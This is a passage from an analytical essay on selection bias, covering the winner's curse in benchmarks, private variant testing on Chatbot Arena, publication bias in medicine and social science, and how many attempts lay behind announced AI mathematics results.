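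Møllersen and Holsbø illustrate the problem using programs that try to predict coin flips. No program can do better than 50% in the long run, and any given program has only a 0.02% chance of getting at least 18 of 20 flips right. But if a thousand programs try, there is an 18% chance that at least one will do so, and its developers could report at least 90% accuracy.

They also give an exact formula for classifiers, programs that sort items such as photographs into categories. Let P_z be the chance that one classifier makes at most z errors on the test. If m classifiers are independent and equally good, the chance that the best of them makes at most z errors is:

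1 − (1 − P_z)^m

This is the formula for at least one success, where "success" means z errors or fewer. Calculating it for every value of z gives the distribution of the winning score, and hence its average. The table shows how much the winning score exceeds the winner's true accuracy, on average, if every entrant has a true accuracy of 90% and the test has 3,000 questions. The first two rows use a normal approximation, and the last three use averages that Møllersen and Holsbø calculated.

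| Equally good entrants | Average winning score | Excess over true accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.3% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 90.8% | 0.8 |
| 100 | 91.35% | 1.35 |
| 1,000 | 91.73% | 1.73 |
| 5,000 | 91.96% | 1.96 |

The excess grows slowly after the first hundred entrants. Test length has a larger effect. With 1,000 entrants, the average excess is 2.9 points on a test of 1,000 questions and 1.0 point on a test of 10,000.

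A winning score that is one or two points too high can hide real progress. Suppose 1,000 classifiers with a true accuracy of 90% have taken the 3,000-question test, and a research group then builds one with a true accuracy of 91.05%. Researchers would normally count this as a significant improvement. But the highest of the 1,000 scores would be 91.73% on average, and the new classifier has only about a 10% chance of matching that, so it would probably look worse than the old record.

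The assumption that all entrants are equal and independent makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Møllersen and Holsbø repeated the 1,000-entrant calculation with true accuracies spread evenly between 87.5% and 90%, and the average excess over the best true accuracy fell from 1.73 points to 1.3. It was 1.4 when the accuracies were equal but the classifiers' errors were correlated, and 1.0 with both changes. They suggest that the winner's curse is therefore weaker in mature fields, where most teams use variants of the same model.

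Møllersen and Holsbø also applied the method to a 2024 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, in which 3,498 teams tried to predict people's obesity risk. The winner scored 91.16%. They estimate that the best true accuracy was about 90.6%, a level that 1,134 teams exceeded on the test. The ranking at the top is therefore weak evidence of who had the best method. In another Kaggle competition, Cassava Leaf, the number of entries did not explain the top score.

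### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In those competitions, everyone can at least see how many teams took part. But companies can also create a best of n privately, by testing several versions of a model and publishing only one score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a website whose ranking of AI models has greatly influenced the industry and the press.

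Visitors to the site enter a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model has a strength s and the chance that model A beats model B is 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)). It then rescales the strengths to resemble chess ratings. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of the votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

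The audit covered 2 million of these contests, 243 models and 42 providers. Public data did not show private tests, so Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had 43 when they included the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic laboratories.

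The researchers could not see the scores of those private variants, so the audit does not show how much Meta or Google gained. They used a simulation to estimate the possible gain. The paper's main text gives an increase of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points from only ten.

They also tried it on the real site. Two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which looked like good candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

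Arena, as the site's operator is now called, correctly replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points for each score, so two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average. But a provider that can choose the higher score benefits from this noise. With the same margins, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

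More votes reduce the noise. Arena's analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that the simulation mixed the effect of choosing a lucky score with the effect of choosing a better variant. Arena considers the second effect a benefit, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

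Luck alone seems to add perhaps 10 or 20 points, so a gain of 50 or more would have to come mostly from real differences between variants. Someone choosing a chatbot has little reason to mind this selection, provided the company releases the version it tested. But the comparison between companies is still unfair. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues showed that a company with weaker models on average can rank above a stronger rival by picking the best of several variants while the rival submits only one.

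A variant may also be better at winning Arena votes without being better at much else. Private tests give companies more of the site's prompts, and Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a related test called ArenaHard but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live site.

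The two sides also disagree about access. The audit describes private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena says that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as the system can handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, where several of the auditors work. Arena did not dispute the count of 27 for Meta. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and Arena had reached $100 million in annualized revenue from its paid evaluation service by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

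In an early response on social media, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing because it didn't address the main point, that a company could submit dozens of models and keep all but the best score secret. Publishing the other scores would show how consistently the company builds good models.

The operator has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025, LMArena (2025), as it was then called, said it would label a score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to list retired models and share all the votes behind the leaderboard. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, applies a "preliminary" label to any model with votes from before its release,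 however many variants the company tested. This label stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, which the policy doesn't define.

Fresh votes help because a variant that was lucky in private testing will probably not be as lucky after release. If the old votes still count, though, some of the excess remains. An 11-point excess based on 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000.

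Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, suggesting three. Arena has done neither. Companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results only with the company concerned. An undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules. Readers still can't tell whether a new model at the top of the leaderboard was the company's only candidate or the best of 27.

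### When a computer can check the win

Machine-checked proofs avoid almost all of these problems. In Ioannidis's formula, a perfect proof checker has an α of zero, because it never accepts a false proof. The denominator then becomes R − Rβ^n, which equals the numerator, so the PPV is 100% however many teams tried.

Real checkers are not quite perfect. A checker that wrongly accepted one bad proof in a million would have about a 1% chance of accepting at least one of 10,000 bad proofs. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by running several checkers on the same proof, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. They also need to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Computer programs are harder to be sure of because a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and generating thousands of programs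 makes it more likely that at least one will.

A checked proof still doesn't reveal the success rate of the system that found it. Reliable checking may even make that rate harder to guess, because laboratories can easily discard thousands of bad proofs with almost no risk of announcing a false one.

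## Studies of which findings get published and reach the news

To count the studies missing from surveys like Sterling's, researchers need a list of every study begun, compiled before the results were known. Such lists are rare, but researchers have used them to count how many successes and how many failures were published.

### Survey experiments

The US National Science Foundation funds Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme that runs survey experiments for researchers chosen by competition. A researcher might, for example, show two versions of a question to random halves of a sample of American adults and compare the answers. TESS keeps an archive of every experiment, including those the researchers never reported.

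Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, tried to find out what had happened to all 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. They searched for papers, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they had found none. They excluded seven experiments published as book chapters and 21 whose fate or results they couldn't establish, leaving 221. They called a result "strong" if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, "null" if all or most of the hypotheses failed, and "mixed" otherwise.

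| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up, not published | Published | Published, as a share of those written up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4% | 34% | 62% | 64% |
| Mixed | 82 | 12% | 39% | 49% | 56% |
| Null | 48 | 65% | 15% | 21% | 59% |

An experiment with a strong result was three times as likely to be published in a journal as one with a null result. The experiments produced about two strong results for every null one, but the journals published nearly six for every null one.

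Most of the null results never reached an editor. Once researchers had written a paper, its chance of publication hardly depended on the result, as the last column shows. This doesn't prove that editors are neutral, because researchers may write up only the null results they expect an editor to like.

Franco and colleagues received detailed explanations from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought that such a paper had no chance of publication, even if they found the result interesting themselves. Nine had turned to other projects. The other two left their null results unpublished but later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, based on weaker studies with smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit.

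The classification relied on how the researchers described their own results, and only 48 results were null. TESS selects proposals by peer review and requires samples large enough to detect a plausible effect, so its null results should be easier to publish than most. Franco and colleagues therefore think publication bias is unlikely to be milder in the rest of social science.

This bias may have become milder since. Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, and 69% responded. Among the 107 experiments that TESS had accepted, 46% of those with null results were published, up from 21% in the earlier period, and the share of null results that researchers never wrote up fell from 65% to 28%. The publication rate for significant results also rose, to 75%, so the gap narrowed only from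 41 percentage points to 30. The comparison is rough because the later survey asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance and had no "mixed" category. The final version, published in 2025 as *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, also describes a bias that is smaller but still present.

Moniz and colleagues also followed 268 studies that researchers ran after TESS rejected their applications, mostly with cheap online samples. These researchers did not write up 41% of their null results, compared with 28% for the TESS experiments. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Still, people plausibly find it easier to abandon a result that cost them little, and an attempt by an AI system can cost a few dollars.

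### Antidepressant trials

Medicine has a better list of studies than TESS. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its study plans before the trials start, and must later report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA therefore learns about failed trials even if the company keeps them out of the journals.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the published literature. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients. An update with the same main title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) added 30 trials, with 13,747 patients, of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

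| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older drugs, positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Older drugs, negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Newer drugs, positive | 15 | 15 | n/a | 0 |
| Newer drugs, negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

For the older drugs, 94% of the trials in the journals appeared positive, whereas the FDA considered 51% of all the trials positive. Unpublished trials account for only part of the difference. In 11 cases, a company or its researchers published a trial that the FDA considered negative or questionable, but in a way that suggested the drug had worked.

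The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs did outperform placebo on average, but a doctor who relied on the journals would have overestimated how well they worked and how often trials showed a benefit.

Companies accurately reported 47% of the negative trials of the newer drugs, up from 11% for the older ones (the update counts four out of 37, one more than the original paper). Turner and colleagues think new rules played a major part in the improvement. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused trials that were not registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. But lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have had the same effect without the rules, and the authorities have rarely enforced the law.

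The improvement also depends heavily on which drugs are in the sample. Companies accurately reported every trial of the two newest drugs, including five negative ones. But the FDA's files contain seven trials of vilazodone, five of them negative, and only the two positive ones appeared in journals. A doctor who searched the journals for trials of vilazodone would have found two successes and no failures.

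The seven trials tested different doses, so they were not equal attempts. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the four newer drugs looked no better in the journals than in the FDA's data. But the FDA approves doses partly because they did well in trials, so leaving out the others also removes many of the failures. Someone who wants to know whether the approved dose works may reasonably ignore the other doses, but finding out how often the company's trials succeed requires counting all seven.

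### Journals that decide before the results are in

In a *registered report*, researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before they collect any data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal guarantees publication whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013 and more than 300 journals now offer it.

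Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports.

The two groups may have tested different kinds of hypothesis. Researchers might choose registered reports when they doubt an idea or want to repeat an experiment that others already distrust, and such studies would fail more often even without publication bias in the ordinary papers. Low quality in the registered reports is a less convincing explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers assessed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and equally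 novel and creative.

If ordinary researchers' hypotheses also hold up 44% of the time, a positive result must be about 30 times as likely to be published as a negative one. The odds of a positive result are 44 to 56 among all the studies and 96 to 4 among the published ones, which is about 30 times higher.

The TESS experiments showed a ratio of only three. Selection of that strength would raise the share of positive results from 44% to about 70%, well short of 96%, though the two fields differ, so the figures need not match. A null result can also be hidden within a published paper if researchers try several analyses until one is significant, or present a secondary finding as the main one, as happened with some of the antidepressant trials. A registered report prevents this too, because the researchers have already said which analysis counts.

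### Estimating what is missing without a list

Most fields have no equivalent of the FDA or TESS. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, tried to measure selection across all of political science using only published articles. They had an AI model, GPT-5 mini, read the full text of 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010 and record which results appeared in the abstracts. On a test sample with expert-checked answers, the model missed fewer features than trained graduate students.

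Of the articles, 39,820 used statistical methods. Among their abstracts, 94% mentioned at least one significant result, 18% mentioned at least one null result, and 1.7% mentioned only null results.

To decide whether 1.7% is too low, Briggs and colleagues worked out how many null results political scientists ought to be getting. They assumed that three quarters of the hypotheses are true, which they consider generous. From earlier research, they took an average power (the chance of detecting a real effect) of 25%. With the usual 5% chance of a false positive, the share of tests that come out significant is:

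0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 20%

The other 80% should be null. If a typical study makes five independent tests of its main claims, all five will be null in 0.8^5, or 33%, of studies. For the observed share to be as low as it is, only about 3.8% of these all-null studies can have led to a published abstract that mentions a null result. The model assumes that every study with a significant result leads to a published abstract that mentions one, which makes that outcome about 26 times as likely for those studies. Under other assumptions, Briggs and colleagues put the ratio at between ten and a hundred, or somewhat more.

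The estimated selection could occur because authors abandon their null results, editors reject them, or authors report them in the body of the paper but not in the abstract. Briggs and colleagues say that their data cannot separate these possibilities.

A paper with many tests will also contain something significant without any selection between papers. Žanko and Culina, in *The significance gap*, examined 358 ecology papers and found at least one significant result in 98.9% of them, which sounds like an extreme case of publication bias. But only half of the individual results were significant, and a typical paper reported 30. Given the number of results in each paper, the formula for at least one success predicts that 99.0% of papers would contain a significant one. (The researchers may have run so many tests because they needed a significant result, so this doesn't clear the journals entirely.)

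The same reasoning could account for the political science figure of 1.7%. With 18 independent tests per study instead of five, only 0.8^18, or 1.8%, of studies would find nothing significant. If instead 90% of hypotheses were true and tests had 80% power, fewer than 1% of five-test studies would have only null results. Either way, the 1.7% would not be evidence that whole studies are missing. But neither case explains why only 18% of abstracts mention a null result, since at least 80% of studies would have produced one.

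The share of abstracts reporting only null results barely changed, from 1.8% in 2010–2014 to 1.7% in 2020–2024, even though far more researchers were sharing their data by the end. The share was higher with *preregistration*, in which researchers publicly record their plan before collecting data but receive no promise of publication. Among 1,098 preregistered articles, 6.3% of abstracts reported only null results and 39% mentioned at least one. This may be partly because researchers who preregister are more willing to report null results. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* compared studies that had won a prize or badge for preregistration with similar studies that had not been preregistered, and found that the share of positive results was no lower in the preregistered group. Preregistration seems to do less to get null results published than a journal's promise to publish.

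Nobody knows whether AI developers filter their results this strongly. If they did, and were 30 times as likely to announce a success as a failure, a system that succeeds in 10% of attempts would succeed in 77% of the attempts the public hears about.

### From journals to newspapers

Journalists then choose among the published findings. *Why Most Biomedical Findings Echoed by Newspapers Turn Out to be False* (Gonon, Konsman and colleagues, 2012) examined newspaper coverage of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The researchers identified 47 scientific papers from the 1990s that led to 347 newspaper articles, then took the ten papers with the most coverage and looked for every related study up to 2011.

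Seven of the ten papers were the first to report their finding. Later research refuted or greatly weakened six of these findings. Nobody had directly tested the seventh, but it looked unlikely. The other three papers followed up earlier work, and later studies confirmed two of them and weakened one.

Newspapers published 223 articles about the ten papers, or about 22 each. They published only 57 about the 67 related studies that Gonon and colleagues used for comparison, fewer than one each. Only one of those 57 articles reported that a finding from the top ten had been weakened.

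Ten papers on one disorder is a small sample, and the most heavily covered findings may be unusual. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers*, Dumas-Mallet, Smith and colleagues (2017) examined 4,723 studies that linked a risk factor to a disease. Each was later included in a *meta-analysis*, a combined analysis of every available study on a question. The researchers checked which studies newspapers had covered and whether their findings matched those of the meta-analyses.

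Newspapers had covered 156 of the studies, and the meta-analyses confirmed 76 of these, or 49%. Newspapers' preference for first findings depended on the subject. For risks that readers can do something about, such as smoking, they covered 13% of first studies and 10% of later ones. For other risks, such as genes, they covered 13% of first studies and only 1.2% of later ones. Of the first studies in this second group that made the news, 16 out of 48 were confirmed, compared with 29 out of 45 later ones.

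Journalists never covered a first study with a null result. They wrote 234 articles about 35 first studies that meta-analyses later contradicted, but only four articles that covered a later null result and mentioned that it refuted the original claim.

The studies journalists chose may have been no worse than the others the journals published. The first published study of an effect often overstates it because of the winner's curse, and journalists mostly followed prestigious journals. Coverage rose steeply with a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite its papers. But the lack of corrections in the news is harder to blame on the journals, because the later studies were available.

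A first success in AI gets attention much as a first study does. If the success is a machine-checked proof, the equivalent of a refutation would be a later test in which the same system fails on similar problems, since nobody will refute the proof itself. If the pattern in medicine carries over, far fewer people will hear about that test than heard about the proof.

### Thin evidence on AI

There is little direct evidence from AI research. No regulator receives the results of every experiment a laboratory runs, and machine-learning researchers rarely register their experiments in advance, so a study like Turner's would have no complete record to compare with the published results. The audit of Chatbot Arena came closer than most work, but the auditors had only the number of private variants, not their scores.

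News coverage of AI results is also harder to check against later research. Gonon and Dumas-Mallet could judge a newspaper story by what later studies found, sometimes more than a decade afterwards, but AI developers often replace a system within months, before outsiders have tested it enough to establish its success rate. The medical and social science studies are good evidence that people filter out failures when nothing stops them, but we can't use them to calculate a correction factor for AI announcements.

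### The case for some selection

In *The state of null results*, a white paper based on a survey of more than 11,000 researchers, 98% saw value in sharing null results. But researchers have limited time to read, and some null results are much more useful than others.

At 25% power, the average that Briggs and colleagues used for political science, a significant result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 5 (0.25/0.05). A null result multiplies them by only 0.79 (0.75/0.95), because a weak study would probably miss a real effect. A reader with time for only one of the two papers would learn more from the significant one. At 80% power, a null result multiplies the odds by 0.21 and is well worth reading. An editor could therefore reasonably reject null results from small studies but welcome those from large ones. By that standard, the null results from TESS experiments that researchers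 never wrote up were among the most worth publishing.

For AI systems too, one failed attempt at a famous problem is hardly worth reporting, but a thousand failed attempts at a problem that a rival system solves half the time would be news.

*Publish or Perish* (Mancoridis, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024) uses a simulation to compare ways for journals to choose which reports to publish. The model represents nature as a row of 30 slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. In each round, ten simulated scientists pull levers ten times each, choosing machines based on what earlier scientists have published. Each then submits a report on the machine whose results would change the published record most. A journal accepts two of the ten reports, and after 15 rounds the researchers measure how far the record is from the true chances.

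The journal scores each report by how much data supports it, how surprising it is and how positive it is. Mancoridis and colleagues tried 20 weights for each factor, which gave 8,000 policies. The more a policy favoured surprising or positive reports, the less accurate the record became, and a slight preference for surprise reduced accuracy more than a slight preference for positive results. Favouring reports with more data made little difference.

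Every policy published the same share of reports, so the simulation can't show whether journals should publish more or fewer. It does show that surprise and success are bad grounds for choosing which reports to publish, at least when readers take the published numbers at face value, as the simulated scientists always do. A reader who knew the journal's preferences could partly correct for them. The simulated scientists also select for surprise before the journal sees any reports, so even the best policies in the model start from a biased set.

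In a separate run of 50 rounds, the model also reproduced something like the ADHD story. When the machines paid out between 30% and 70% of the time, the record became less accurate in the early rounds because journals published lucky streaks. It recovered only after later scientists went back to the same machines. Scientists in the model have little reason to go back, because an attempt to overturn an established result looks unlikely to succeed.

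A journal can avoid much of this by selecting studies on their question and method, as registered reports do. According to *Editorial Perspective*, an article on mental health research, *Cortex* rejects about 10% of the plans it receives but none of the finished studies whose plans it has accepted. Rejecting plans is still selection, but it can't favour positive results because there are no results yet.

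Researchers could also report every result but describe some more briefly than others. *Reporting all results efficiently* proposes a framework for doing this in the social sciences, starting with experiments, where researchers often already write an analysis plan in advance. An AI laboratory that tried 600 problems and solved six could publish the six proofs and state in one sentence that it did not solve the other 594.

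## AI milestones and the attempts behind them

An AI laboratory could easily count its failures, because its computers can log every run. Few of the announcements of 2025 and 2026 included such a count, and the laboratories and researchers who published one did not all count the same thing.

### A workshop paper and ten old proofs

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system called The AI Scientist-v2 that picks a question in machine learning, runs experiments and writes a paper about them. In 2025 the company submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers scored one of them highly enough for acceptance, and Sakana announced that a paper written entirely by AI had passed peer review. It then withdrew the paper, as it had agreed to do beforehand. (The workshop specialised in negative results, and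 the paper reported one.)

Workshops are easier to get into than the main conference, and the one that reviewed Sakana's three papers accepted about 70% of submissions. If each paper had an independent 70% chance, the probability of at least one acceptance was 1 − 0.3^3, or about 97%, and the expected number of acceptances was about two.

Sakana disclosed the two rejections, which makes the result more informative. Suppose a reader is unsure whether each of the system's papers has a 70% chance of acceptance, like the average submission, or only 30%. Learning that at least one of three was accepted favours 70% by a ratio of about 1.5, but learning that exactly one was accepted favours 30% by a ratio of about 2.3. The count still omits the papers that were never submitted, since Sakana's staff chose the three they thought best from a larger batch.

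In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had in fact found solutions that other people had already published, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Weil deleted the post.

The mistake came from the word "open". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, had marked a problem as open if he didn't know of a solution. Mark Sellke, one of the researchers involved, had described the work more carefully, saying that it took thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems *listed* as open. Weil's post didn't give even a rough number of queries. Finding those solutions was a useful literature search, but it is almost no evidence of whether GPT-5 could prove a new theorem.

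### Counting the failures on Erdős problems

By January 2026, AI models were solving Erdős problems that nobody seemed to have solved before. Terence Tao confirmed the first autonomous solution on January 4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Later that month, Neel Somani used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 281, in number theory. Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, because the proof was rather different from earlier ones that might have influenced the model.

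Tao warned in a post that such results gave a skewed picture, because people seldom publish negative results while positive ones go viral. He pointed to a new database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven were recording failures as well as successes. The database showed a success rate of one to two per cent, with most successes on the easier problems.

More than 600 Erdős problems were open at the time, so that rate amounts to about six to twelve solutions over the whole list. Tao still considered the tools useful. They will probably fail on any particular problem a mathematician has in mind, but they solve a few that the mathematician would never have looked at.

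A community wiki, which Tao hosts alongside a copy of the problem list, records AI contributions to Erdős problems. Its contributors separate full solutions from partial ones and note when somebody later finds an earlier proof. Readers can use the wiki to check whether a claimed solution is new, but they can't reliably estimate a success rate from it because most people who try a problem and fail never add an entry. According to its introduction, the problems also differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and many have received little attention.

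#### From 700 problems to five new solutions

Google DeepMind provided the most detailed count of that period in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026). Its researchers used an AI system based on the company's Gemini model to attempt 700 problems that Bloom's website listed as open. A second AI step discarded answers that looked wrong, and human mathematicians graded the rest.

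| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate answers that passed the AI check | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that experts could grade clearly | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct, and an answer to the question Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 0.7% |

The AI check was far too lenient, since experts found fundamental errors in 137 of the 200 answers. Another 50 were correct only if the problem was read in a way that made it trivial, for example because the website's wording had left out a condition. Of the remaining 13 answers, which were meaningful solutions, eight were already in the literature.

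The same experiment gives a success rate of 30%, 9%, 1.9% or 0.7%, depending on the stage at which someone stops counting. News reports and summaries appeared to disagree because they used different stages. The 1.9% figure measures how often the system settles a question on the list, and the 0.7% figure how often it produces new mathematics.

The researchers concluded that the 13 problems had stayed open more from obscurity than difficulty. This matters for the argument about luck because, when few people have tried a problem, there is no long record of failed attempts to compare a success with.

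### Ten results in August, one in September

The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 also came from a test on what OpenAI called "a collection of Erdős problems". On August 1, the company announced ten results in geometry, coding theory, group theory and other fields. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as "a selection of ten results" from an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. Staff used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument.

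OpenAI did not say how large a set the selection came from. Willison (2026) pointed out the same day that there was no news on how many problems the company had spent money on without solving them.

Three weeks later, the number theorist Frank Calegari repeated a rumour on his blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2% (Persiflage, 2026, *OpenAI, updated*). He said he didn't know how close his source was to the project, and that he might be showing confirmation bias because the figure was in the range he had expected. A reader replied with another rumour, that OpenAI had plenty of unreleased results, which would make 2% too low. Calegari agreed that he couldn't say how that affected the count.

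OpenAI did say that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 in total at its public rates. (Tokens are the word fragments that AI companies bill for.) Willison took this to mean up to $2,000 for each problem, but OpenAI's wording reads as a total for all ten.

Either way, the figure covers only the attempts that found solutions. If OpenAI did try 500 problems, and each failure cost as much as each success, the total was about $100,000, or $10,000 for each announced result instead of $200. On Willison's reading it would be $100,000 per result. The failures could easily have cost more than the successes, because a model can stop once it finds a proof but otherwise runs until it gives up or reaches its limit.

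In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. According to *Scientific American*, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the effort used 10,000 AI agents working together and cost millions of dollars in computing power.

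The 10,000 agents made one very expensive attempt, not 10,000 separate ones, because they shared their work and most of them may have contributed to the proof. The formula for at least one success doesn't apply here because it assumes that projects work separately. The missing number is how many other problems, if any, a group of that size worked on without solving. One success in two such efforts would suggest a remarkable system, and so would one in five, but at several million dollars each, the difference would matter to anyone planning the next one.

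### The 4,000 problems behind the October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and, for the first time with a release of this kind, said how many problems it had tried. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 research problems and that the manuscripts form 372 sets of related results. That is a success rate of about 9.3%.

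Some of the 372 results fall short of a solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The table applies these percentages to the 372.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of about 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any released result | 372 | 9.3% |
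| Full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| Any released result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

As of October 10, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in those Lean proofs matched the original problems, so the last row was not final either. More Lean proofs were also still arriving, and the lack of one did not suggest that a result was wrong.

Errors were found quickly. Grossman (2026), in *Mathslopapocalypse*, cites a Retraction Watch report that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers and revised 14 within a day. Leech and colleagues consider this amount of repair normal for research at the frontier of mathematics. Even if the three withdrawals removed three whole results, the success rate would fall only from 9.3% to 9.2%. Undiscovered mistakes could matter more, since a few days is very little time to read 722 papers.

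#### One prompt each, but how many runs?

OpenAI said that a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports the same but says "most" instead of "almost all". The method was therefore very different from the one used for Navier–Stokes.

The description covers how each successful run worked but leaves open how many runs each problem received. If OpenAI gave the same prompt to fifty separate agents and one of them found a proof, a single agent would still have produced the result from a single prompt. The success rate per attempt could then be much lower than the 9.3% rate per problem. The company published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

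OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. As in August, the average excludes failed attempts. If those cost as much as the successes, OpenAI spent $400,000 to $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

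In the most celebrated result, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros have real part exactly 1/2, and mathematicians had previously ruled out only a thin sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie. OpenAI said that this result did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it used far more than three hours of computing. The result therefore doesn't belong in an estimate, based on the 9.3%, of how likely the standard procedure is to produce something this important.

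OpenAI did the counting itself, and outsiders can't repeat it because the model was unreleased. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's recommendations on publication but refused to stop this testing, saying it needed to keep evaluating its frontier models.

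#### A rate of 45%

Leech and colleagues call 372 out of 4,000 "insanely impressive", but add that it is lower than the 45% rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They cite a social media post by Elliot Glazer for the 45% rate, and in their summary they do not name the announcement or the problems it was based on.

The 45% figure is hard to match with anything OpenAI had announced by then. Navier–Stokes was a single problem. OpenAI gave no official count of the problems attempted for the ten August results, and the rumoured count of 500 implies a success rate of 2%. A 45% rate would imply about 22 problems, which is possible but far from 500. The 45% most likely refers to a smaller set of problems, chosen in some other way. Until someone identifies that set, the figure can't support a claim that the model did worse in October, or any other comparison.

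### The Riemann hypothesis in November

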